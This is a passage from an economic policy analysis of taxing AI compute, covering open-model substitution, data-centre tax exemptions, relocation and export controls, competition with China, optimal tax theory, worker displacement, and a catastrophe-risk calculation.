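Figures from earlier sections give rough values for these quantities. Chinese models, which include many of the best open-weight ones, are about seven months behind American models. The price of a given quality of AI has halved every ten or eleven weeks, so in seven months it falls to about 13 per cent of what it was. If a task costs $1 on the newest closed model, and cost $1 seven months ago on the model that was newest then, it should now cost about 13 cents on an open model that is seven months behind.

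The gap in quality is harder to convert into money. At METR's rate, seven months is almost two doublings of the time horizon, so the open model can handle tasks about a quarter as long. Suppose this means that it completes 75 per cent of a company's tasks and the closed model completes 90 per cent. Suppose also that self-hosting costs $500,000 a year in engineers and spare machines. With ten million tasks a year, that adds 5 cents to each. If a failure costs $10, the company switches at a tax of

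(0.18 + 0.15 × 10)/1 − 1 = 68 per cent.

| Cost of a failed task | Switching rate with 1 million tasks a year | Switching rate with 10 million tasks a year |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | 23% | Already uses the open model |
| $6 | 53% | 8% |
| $10 | 113% | 68% |
| $20 | 263% | 218% |

The ceiling therefore varies by company. Large companies with routine work leave first, and those for which mistakes are expensive stay longest. A 3 per cent tax, like those before Congress, would make hardly any companies leave. At the larger company, it would shift only the tasks whose failure costs between $5.47 and $5.67. A 100 per cent tax would raise that upper limit to about $12.

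These rates are sensitive to the gap in quality. If the open model completed 85 per cent of tasks instead of 75, the larger company's switching rate in the last row would fall from 218 per cent to 18 per cent. This is a problem for a lasting slowdown, which needs a tax rate that keeps rising. If the tax slows the leading developers while open-weight developers keep improving, the tax rate at which companies switch falls as the tax rises.

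Taxing cloud companies that host open models only modestly discourages customers from switching to those models. Suppose a company pays $1 a task before tax for a closed model and could rent an open one for 13 cents, with no hosting costs of its own, and each failure costs it $10. It switches at a tax rate of 63 per cent if the open model is tax-free and 72 per cent if the same tax applies to both. If the open model is taxed, the government then collects tax on 13 cents a task instead of $1.

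### Evidence from state tax exemptions

Most American states exempt data centres' servers and other equipment from sales tax if the owner invests enough and creates a few dozen jobs. These exemptions are a test of how data centres respond to tax. Their cost to states has grown enormously. The figures below come from TechRadar's *‘They seem to have more money than God’* for Virginia; Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, for Georgia; The Texas Tribune (2026) for Texas; and Fortune (2026) for Ohio.

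| State | Earlier cost or forecast | Recent cost |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $57m, forecast in 2021 | Almost $2bn |
| Georgia | $18m in 2018 | $474m in 2025 |
| Texas | $5.4m in 2015 | $3.2bn, forecast for two years |
| Ohio | $136m, forecast for 2025 | Nearly $1.6bn in 2025 |

These sums show that the industry grew, but showing that the exemptions caused the growth would require an estimate of how many data centres would have come without them.

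Virginia's legislative auditor, JLARC, found in *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) that the exemption was worth about 21 per cent of the cost of running a data centre for 20 years. On a scale that an incentives researcher had developed from projects across the country, a saving of that size would account for up to 90 per cent of the activity. JLARC warned that the method considers only costs and leaves out other reasons to choose Virginia, such as its dense fibre-optic network and its closeness to federal customers.

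Georgia's first evaluation of its data-centre tax exemption, in 2022, used Virginia's estimate of 90 per cent. In 2025, Justice and Shepherd, at the University of Georgia, used tax records for 34 data centres in the state and a list of data centres in all 50 states. Their model controls for lasting differences between places and for changes in electricity prices, wages and the supply of workers. They conclude that the exemption was responsible for 30 per cent of data-centre activity in Georgia, which means the state also gave up tax on the 70 per cent that would have come without it.

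Georgia's auditors at first credited the exemption with all the jobs they counted, 28,350 in construction and 5,471 permanent. GPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster, reported the correction three weeks later. Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) now attributes 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 permanent jobs to the exemption. The additional activity brought the state $41.5 million in tax, about 9 cents for each dollar it gave up.

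The audits in Texas show only whether companies kept their promises. By July 2026 the state had checked just 20 of 138 qualifying data centres, partly because owners have five years to meet the conditions. Six of the 20 had broken the conditions, at least four by creating too few jobs, and must repay the tax. The chair of the Senate Finance Committee plans a bill to reform or repeal the exemption.

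Ohio stopped accepting new applications for the exemption in the spring of 2026. Its Chamber of Commerce had commissioned a study that found $2.10 in tax revenue for every dollar the state gave up, but Justice and Shepherd, in their account of the study, mention no estimate of what companies would have built without the exemption. Continued building in Ohio during the pause would be better evidence than any of these models.

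Georgia's result gives a rough elasticity. State and local sales taxes there come to about 7.5 per cent, so if charging them would cut activity by 30 per cent, the elasticity is about −5. That is far larger in magnitude than any estimate for AI's customers. At that elasticity, a 3 per cent tax on equipment would drive away 14 per cent of new construction, and a 10 per cent tax would drive away 38 per cent.

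According to Justice and Shepherd, companies choosing a site first rule out places prone to natural disasters, then compare roads, fibre and electricity, and consider tax breaks only once they have a shortlist. A small tax difference can decide between neighbouring states such as Georgia and Tennessee because they are otherwise so similar. Mexico and Texas differ in many more ways, so a national tax would probably drive away a smaller share of companies than a state tax would.

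### Would American AI move abroad?

ITIF argues that a compute tax would send investment and innovation to other countries without slowing AI worldwide. It points out that companies are already looking at Brazil and Mexico, and that the United Arab Emirates has long wanted to become a data-centre hub. According to PYMNTS, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo made a more cautious version of the argument to the *Wall Street Journal*, warning that heavy taxation could push American AI development overseas.

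ITIF's argument is strong against a tax that covers only American data centres or chips. While chips are scarce, foreign buyers will take any that American companies give up. Even if most data centres stayed, as Georgia's figures suggest they would, they would pay the tax and AI would not slow much.

The relocation argument is weak against a tax on customers, because an American law firm would owe the same tax on its AI whether the computers running it were in Ohio or Brazil. Moving the computers abroad doesn't necessarily move the company either. Kravcenko, in *As the US debates taxing AI, why should Latvia care?*, expects that if American computing moved to Latvia, most of the taxable profit would stay where the developer keeps its intellectual property, contracts and billing. The United States could therefore still tax the company's revenue or cap its worldwide research.

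The company itself would have to move abroad to escape those rules. Irwin and colleagues accept that this risk is real, because research finds that innovative companies and inventors tend to move where tax rates are lower. They suggest phasing in the tax only once AI profits are very large. An established developer that left would also have to move its researchers, and it would still owe any tax on sales to American customers.

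ITIF itself links the search for foreign sites to resistance from state and federal policymakers. Bans and moratoria can therefore also send data centres abroad. A company that can't get permission to build has a stronger reason to leave than one that must pay 3 per cent more.

### Export controls as a fence

The United States could make relocation harder by controlling where American chips go. A rule requiring licences for foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than about 750 H100s took effect on 19 November 2026.

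The rule applies to chips already abroad as well as to new shipments. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre needs a licence to start renting that much computing power to a Chinese company, even through a middleman. Companies already doing so have 90 days to get one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers remote access used to train models for restricted customers. The Vanguard USA reports that Washington may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

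This could slow China's developers while American ones pay a tax, but it would do little to stop American companies from moving. Advanced chips now need a licence to enter Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exception for companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports the shipment. An American developer could therefore avoid a domestic chip tax by building in Brazil. To prevent that, the government would have to end the exception or issue licences only to companies that pay the tax.

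The rule may also be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, used to advise that these controls didn't cover the sale of computing as a service. The bureau had asked Congress to extend its powers. The House passed a bill to do so in January 2026, but it has stalled in the Senate.

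### President Trump's threatened tax

On 20 November 2026 President Trump said that American companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centres in other countries. He gave no details and said he hadn't yet told his officials, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*. He wants more data centres at home, not slower AI deployment, but a similar charge would make it harder for companies to avoid a domestic compute tax by building abroad. If a $1 billion data centre owes $200 million in Texas and nothing in Mexico, a 20 per cent charge on the Mexican one removes the tax advantage of moving.

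Congress would have to pass the tax, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* points out, and Democrats will control both houses from January. The law would also have to cover rented machines, or a Mexican company could build the data centre and lease it to an American developer. Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* reports that Trump didn't say whether leased sites would count.

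Companies also build abroad for reasons unrelated to tax. Some governments require their citizens' data to stay in the country, and users get faster responses from a nearby data centre. A charge equal to the American tax would not remove those reasons. With a much higher charge, American companies could lose foreign customers, perhaps to Chinese providers.

### Competition with China

The most common objection to slowing American AI is that China would take the lead. The strength of this objection depends on the size of the tax. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. A 10 per cent compute tax would delay American capability by one to four weeks, a small part of that lead. A 100 per cent tax would delay it by a few months, which could eliminate most of the lead if Chinese developers kept their present pace.

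The group doubts that they would, because they would have less American work to copy. It therefore estimates that China would need about a year to catch up even after a complete American halt. It also thinks American laboratories are badly protected against theft. If the laboratories race ahead, China may get the most powerful models almost as soon as they exist. A slower pace would give the laboratories time to improve security and might increase their lead.

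This reply weakens if American laboratories protect their work better, because a slowdown in the United States would then slow China less. But China would also have to discover more by itself, which would widen the gap. Either way, the United States gains some time, probably not much more than a year. To use that time safely, the government would need regular, reliable estimates of how far behind China is, and the ability to lift the tax quickly if the gap closed.

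### Agreement between countries

The AI Futures Project thinks international agreements could provide years, potentially decades, of extra time. They would remove most of the reason to relocate and the fear of falling behind, but only if each country could check that the others weren't hiding large numbers of chips. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, would tie the pace of American development to such agreements and add export controls against countries outside them. TechRadar reports that the bill includes penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

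A tax requires less trust between governments than a joint limit on capability, because each government can collect it from customers in its own country. The main obstacle is American retaliation. When European countries introduced taxes on the revenue of digital companies, most of which were American, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues expect the same response to a token tax and propose that a group of willing countries adopt it together. The EU was able to enforce its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition because its market is too large for companies to abandon.

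Such a group could slow AI use among its own members, but it would do less to slow gains in capability. If customers in the group provide 30 per cent of a developer's revenue, a 20 per cent tax on that revenue costs the developer no more than a 6 per cent tax on all its sales.

For taxes on data centres, the group could borrow a rule from the global minimum tax. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits wherever they earn them. If one country charges less, the company's home country can collect the difference, and if the home country doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. Under a similar rule for computing, members that charge 20 per cent could collect the other 15 points from the owner of a data centre in a country that charges 5 per cent.

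A company would then gain nothing by moving to a low-tax country unless it also stopped doing business in all the member countries. But the minimum tax also shows how much depends on the US government. In January 2026, after it threatened to retaliate, the participating countries agreed to exempt American-owned groups from both backup rules. The same exemption from a compute tax would exclude most leading AI developers.

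## Whether slowing AI by tax is worth its cost

Economists' models of robots and automation support a tax of roughly 1 to 10 per cent to protect workers. A tax of that size would probably delay the use of AI by a few weeks at most. A much higher tax makes sense only if AI could cause a catastrophe and extra time would make one less likely. The calculation for that case is simple, but nobody knows what values to use in it.

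### Two theorems against taxing compute

In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government should not tax what businesses use in production, such as steel, lorries or computing power. It should instead tax what households earn and buy. Suppose a law firm can check a contract with $100 of a paralegal's time or $95 of AI. A 10 per cent tax raises the cost of the AI to $104.50, so the firm uses the paralegal. Checking the contract now takes $5 more of the economy's resources, and the government collects nothing from the tax. A tax on the finished legal work would have raised money without changing how the firm does it.

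The theorem assumes that the government can set a separate tax rate for everything households buy or sell, and that it taxes away any pure profits. It also assumes that markets are competitive and that production doesn't harm bystanders. The United States is far from meeting these conditions. It has no federal sales tax on most goods, and Nvidia's margins are far above what a competitive market would allow. This weakens the theorem as an argument against a compute tax, but it doesn't show that such a tax would do any good.

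Kenneth Judd and Christophe Chamley showed in the mid-1980s that the best tax rate on income from capital falls to zero in the long run. A tax on this income takes a larger share of people's savings the longer they stay invested. An investment that earns 5 per cent a year earns only 3.5 per cent after a 30 per cent tax on that income. After ten years the investor has 13 per cent less than without the tax, and after 40 years 44 per cent less. People respond by saving less, so companies have fewer machines and wages are lower.

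This result also depends on strong assumptions. Families must plan for their descendants as carefully as for themselves, the economy must settle into a steady state, and investors must believe the government's promises about future tax rates. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, add that economists in this tradition usually assume the government can build up savings and live on them later. If it must balance its budget every year, the best tax on capital is above zero. Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning showed in 2020 that the best long-run tax can be positive even in Judd's model, if people are reluctant enough to shift spending from one year to another.

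Chamley's conclusion applies only in the long run. His solution taxes capital heavily at first, because owners can't undo investments they have already made. This exception would soon cover very little computing power. As long as total computing power triples every year, two thirds of it is less than a year old, so a tax would mostly affect investments that companies could still cancel.

### Albrecht's case against a tax, and perhaps for a subsidy

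Albrecht applies both theorems to a compute tax, because computing power is an input to other products and data centres are capital. He expects workers to pay much of the tax. If investors can easily put their money elsewhere, they will build fewer data centres until their after-tax return recovers, and workers with fewer tools will earn less. He compares the tax to making ladders expensive to protect people who climb coconut trees with their bare hands, and argues that it would be better to make ladders cheap and tax the coconuts.

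Albrecht also warns that the tax would build up along the supply chain, much as he says a 10 per cent tariff on car parts can become a 30 per cent tax on the car. That exaggerates the effect of a compute tax that the government charges only once. If a product costs $100 to make, including $5 of computing power, a 10 per cent tax on compute adds 50 cents.

He then asks whether the government should subsidise compute. With every chip Nvidia makes, the industry may learn how to make the next one more cheaply, and later buyers benefit without paying for it. AI may also resemble steam power or electricity, which led to inventions in many other industries without the original producers profiting from them. In either case, companies would buy too little computing power without a subsidy. Albrecht isn't convinced by his own argument, since Nvidia may keep most of the benefit of its experience, and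 he doubts that anyone knows how to design the subsidy. He is equally sceptical of people who justify a tax by asserting that AI will kill everyone.

The table shows how the cost of a tax grows with its rate, using the earlier example of buyers who would spend 100 without the tax and have an elasticity of demand of −1. The lost value is what buyers lose beyond the tax the government collects. The delay assumes that effective compute doubles every 2.9 months.

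| Tax | Government collects | Lost value | Delay in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.4 | 12 days |
| 100% | 50 | 19 | 2.9 months |
| 300% | 75 | 64 | 5.8 months |

Raising the tax rate from 100 to 300 per cent doubles the delay but more than triples the loss. At low rates, buyers give up only uses that were barely worth the price, but at high rates they also give up valuable ones.

Bayesian Investor's *compute tax* (2026), a blog post in reply, accepts that the tax is inefficient but asks what a government should do if it still faces a debt crisis when its better taxes already raise nearly all they can. That is a reason to tax compute for revenue in an emergency, but it doesn't support using the tax to slow AI.

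The usual case against taxing capital is that workers need machines in order to become more productive. According to TaxProf Blog, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that advanced AI and robots undermine this case. Albrecht replies that it holds until robots have taken over completely.

### How the tax system favours machines

Both theorems describe the best possible tax system, and Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the American system is far from it. They put the effective tax on labour at 25.5 to 33.5 per cent. The rate on software and equipment fell from about 20 per cent in 2000 to 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform. More generous depreciation rules explain about half of the fall.

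Suppose a worker would do a job for $75 after tax. With a tax of 25.5 per cent, the employer has to pay about $101. If a machine can do the job for $95, the employer buys it and saves about $6. But the machine uses up nearly $95 of resources to replace work that someone would have done for $75, so the economy as a whole loses almost $20.

In the model that Acemoglu and colleagues use, the best policy taxes labour at 18.2 per cent and capital at 26.7 per cent. Employment rises by 4 per cent, but people's overall gain is worth only 0.38 per cent of their consumption. If Congress leaves the existing rates alone, the next best choice is an extra 10.15 per cent tax on automation. Companies would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15 per cent. The machine in the example saves about 6 per cent, so the worker would keep the job. The tax would raise employment across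 the economy by 1.14 per cent.

A compute tax can't target these cases because it applies to every use of computing. One of the paper's reforms combines a 12.9 per cent automation tax with a lower tax on capital in general.

AI is also getting cheaper so quickly that few tasks stay in the price range where the tax could prevent automation. If the price of a given quality of AI halves every ten or eleven weeks, a task that costs the same with AI as with a worker will be 10.15 per cent cheaper to automate about 11 days later. The tax would therefore save the job for less than two weeks, unless human oversight or other costs made up most of the expense of automating it.

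Critics dispute the estimated tax rates. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel argues that the tax code treats wages and equipment equally, because companies have always deducted wages immediately and since the 2025 tax package can do the same with equipment. A company that buys a $100 machine saves $21 in tax at once and later pays 21 per cent of what the machine earns. The government in effect pays about a fifth of the cost and takes about a fifth of the return, so the tax doesn't discourage a purchase that would just break even without it.

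However, this means the company pays almost no tax on a machine that only just breaks even, which fits the low figure Michel criticises. His comparison uses averages of 17 per cent for federal taxes on labour and 25 to 35 per cent for taxes on investment. The investment figures include tax on unusually large profits, so they are little help in judging how tax affects the decision to buy one more machine. His argument about payroll tax is better. If employers pass the tax on through lower wages, it doesn't make workers more expensive to hire, although lower take-home pay may still discourage some people from working.

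The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the tax burden on automation hurts workers* disputes the idea that some automation brings almost no benefit. It argues that self-checkout machines may not make cashiers more productive at the till, but they free cashiers to do other useful work in the shop. The strength of this objection depends on whether cashiers find such work.

### Giving displaced workers time

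Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi show why a slowdown can help even if everyone eventually finds a new job. Suppose a worker who earned $50,000 a year has to live on $20,000 a year for two years while retraining, then earns $55,000 a year for the next 20 years. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, the later gain is worth slightly more than the loss. The worker would come out ahead if they could borrow against future pay, but with no savings and no access to a loan they would spend two years in hardship.

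Companies ignore this hardship when they decide how quickly to automate. A tax that slows them down moves income from later years to the years when displaced workers need it most. Beraja and Zorzi find that the slowdown makes the economy more efficient even if the government doesn't care about inequality, and a 2022 version of their paper estimates the welfare gain at 4 per cent. But the tax has to delay AI long enough to be useful, since a three-week delay does very little for a worker who needs two years to retrain.

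Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning consider a government that cares about inequality but can't set a different income tax for every occupation. Robots lower some people's wages more than others', so a small tax on robots narrows the gap in a way that income tax can't. Using estimates of how robots affected American wages, they arrive at a tax of 1 to 3.7 per cent of a robot's value. At the growth rate Bain found for token use, and with an elasticity of −1, a 3.7 per cent tax would delay the use of AI by about eight days. A lasting slowdown needs a rising tax rate, but Costinot and Werning find that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows.

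*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2020) concludes that the best robot tax falls to zero once today's routine workers, who can no longer switch occupations, have retired. Keeping the tax longer would encourage young people to train for work that machines will soon take over. This assumes that young people can find occupations that machines won't take over during their careers, which is much less certain with AI than with factory robots.

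Another model of the US economy, in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, suggests that even workers would prefer lower taxes on capital during a period of automation. But that policy raises workers' welfare by only 0.7 per cent, compared with 21.6 per cent for entrepreneurs, so a modest error in the model could turn the workers' gain into a loss.

### South Korea's smaller tax break

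The closest real test of a robot tax is South Korea's cut in tax relief for automation. In August 2017, Yoon's *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* reported that the cut might slow automation, though the new government's main purpose was to reduce tax breaks for large companies. From 2018, the tax credit fell from 5 to 3 per cent of the purchase price for medium-sized companies and from 3 to 1 per cent for large ones. Small companies kept their 7 per cent credit.

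A joint study in Braun (2026), *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, found that Korean industries then installed about 30 per cent fewer robots a year than they would have if they had followed the trend in Japanese industries. Affected companies also invested less overall, by about 3 per cent of their total assets.

On average, the affected companies did not hire more people, but those with easier access to money increased their workforce by about 4 per cent. Their total wage bill hardly changed, so the new jobs were probably low-paid. Their sales and profits also rose, which suggests that the old credit had led them to buy robots they didn't need. Companies short of money simply invested less. An earlier version of the study, *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025), had reported higher employment at affected companies in general.

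The fall in robot installations is too large to be a reaction to price alone. The after-credit cost of a $100,000 robot rose from $95,000 to $97,000 for a medium-sized company. A 30 per cent drop in purchases would imply an elasticity of about −17, far beyond any estimate for AI. Only about a quarter of large companies had claimed the credit, according to earlier research that Braun cites. The government also raised other taxes on big business at the time, so companies may have expected worse to come. When the researchers compared robot numbers in absolute rather than proportional terms, the difference from Japan was not statistically significant.

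*Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) provides further evidence that robot purchases respond to tax, finding that Japanese companies eligible for an equipment tax credit bought more robots. But robot prices in South Korea were roughly stable around the time of the reform, while AI prices have fallen so fast that the decline would offset a 2 per cent increase in about two days.

### Before and after AI runs the economy

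Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, divide the future into two stages, each with its own best tax. In the first, machines take over more and more work, but people still own the machines and consume most of what they produce. The government then has to rely less on taxing wages. If labour's share of output is s and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to pay, the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is

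s/(1 + εs).

With ε = 0.5, this falls from 46 per cent of output when labour earns 60 per cent of income to less than 10 per cent when labour earns 10 per cent. American governments now collect about 25 per cent of output in tax, so they would have to turn to taxes on consumption, which also reach people who live off their wealth.

For this stage, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, prefer taxes on AI services sold to consumers. They would exempt businesses, for the reason Diamond and Mirrlees gave, so a token tax of this kind would not slow automation at work. They compare a compute tax at this stage to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

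In the second stage, AI systems own most of the capital and reinvest nearly everything they earn, so taxes on wages and consumption no longer reach those earnings. The government would have to tax the capital itself, choosing how much to take each year as a forester chooses how much of a growing forest to cut. In the simplest version, the best rate is 1 − β, where β is the value people now place on a dollar of consumption next year. If β is 0.96, the tax is 4 per cent a year.

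The rate is independent of AI's productivity only because of a convenient assumption about how people value extra consumption. With another common assumption and capital that grows by 20 per cent a year before tax, the rate is about 11 per cent. Growth would then fall to 7 per cent a year, compared with 15 per cent under the 4 per cent tax. A tax meant only to share AI's wealth could therefore slow AI a great deal.

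A tax might also influence what companies invent. Korinek and Lockwood describe research by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in which a tax on technology that replaces workers leads companies to develop more tools that help workers. The tax stops having this effect once human labour has lost most of its value, so it would have to come early.

Growiec and colleagues would begin by subsidising AI, because in their model this lets the government redistribute more to manual workers, who earn less than office workers. The government can see what people earn but not what they could earn, so if it is too generous, some office workers will cut their hours to qualify for help. AI makes this less tempting by lowering office workers' pay relative to manual workers' pay.

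Once AI has lowered office pay so far that accountants think about becoming electricians, the government has to help accountants instead of electricians. More AI then widens the pay gap between the two, so the government should tax AI and subsidise ordinary machinery. A universal basic income wouldn't change this. The model doesn't include a tax rate.

### A tax for the risk of catastrophe

None of these models includes the possibility that AI could kill large numbers of people. Korinek and Lockwood leave out existential risk because they study taxes as a source of revenue. They do include Pigouvian taxes among the standard recommendations of tax theory. The Diamond–Mirrlees theorem doesn't rule out such taxes, because it assumes that production harms no bystanders.

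To calculate the tax, let p be the probability of catastrophe that a year of AI research adds, L the loss if it happens, and S what developers spend on research compute that year. Then

tax rate = p × L/S.

Suppose S is $200 billion worldwide and each life is worth $1 million, a low figure by American standards. A catastrophe that kills 10 million people would cost $10 trillion, and one that kills all 8 billion would cost $8,000 trillion.

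| Probability added in a year | Tax if 10 million people die | Tax if everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 40% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 4,000% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 40,000% |

The highest rate in the table is 800,000 times the lowest, and informed people could defend nearly any of them. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate p. The loss is almost as uncertain, because these figures leave out everyone who would have been born later, and counting them could multiply the last column many times over. Using American estimates of the value of a life would multiply both columns by at least ten.

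The calculation still rules out some positions. Someone who thinks a year of research adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction can't consistently consider a 3 per cent tax adequate. If they worried only about a disaster that kills about 10 million people, at the same probability, they would have no reason to support a 100 per cent tax.

Even very high rates cause only a limited delay. If e is 1 and effective compute doubles every 2.9 months, a 40 per cent tax on research compute delays capability by six weeks, and a 4,000 per cent tax by about 15 months. At 4,000 per cent, the tax is close to a ban, and a cap would give the government more control over the result. A uniform rate would also charge a hospital far too much and a frontier developer too little.

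### What a year's delay would cost

A delay also postpones AI's benefits. Suppose AI would raise world output by 5 per cent, or about $6 trillion a year, and prevent a tenth of the world's 60 million deaths each year. At $1 million per life, the deaths prevented are worth another $6 trillion a year. A one-year delay would then cost $12 trillion.

The delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of extinction by at least 12/8,000, or 0.15 percentage points. If the risk is 5 per cent, a year of preparation has to bring it down to 4.85 per cent or lower. If the risk is only 0.1 per cent, the delay isn't worth it even if it removes the danger entirely. Nor is it worth it if the worst possible outcome is 10 million deaths, because that loss, $10 trillion, is less than the cost of waiting.

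A delay must reduce the risk by more to be worthwhile if AI would improve medicine than if it would only speed up growth. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, a year's delay would cost $36 trillion and would have to reduce the risk by 0.45 percentage points to justify that cost. The economist Charles Jones, whose 2024 paper on existential risk Korinek and Lockwood cite, explains why the type of benefit matters. As people get richer, extra income matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should accept little risk for the sake of growth, but they may accept much more for a technology that could save their lives.

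Postponing a catastrophe has some value even if it becomes no less likely. If people have 40 years left on average and a life is valued at $1 million, each year of life is worth $25,000, and an extra year for 8 billion people is worth $200 trillion. If the chance of extinction is 5 per cent, putting it off by a year is worth $10 trillion, which covers most of the $12 trillion cost. To make up the remaining $2 trillion, the delay has to reduce the risk by only 0.025 percentage points.

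But a slowdown can also increase the risk of extinction, if development shifts to less careful developers or an overhang builds up. By the same figures, an increase of 0.15 percentage points in that risk would be as bad as losing a whole year of AI's benefits.

The cost also depends on the type of tax. A tax on customers postpones the benefits of models that already exist, most of which pose little danger of extinction. A tax or cap on research postpones only the benefits that future models would add. If existing models could provide a third of the $12 trillion, delaying only research for a year would cost $8 trillion. That delay would be worth its cost if it reduced the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, even without counting the value of postponement.
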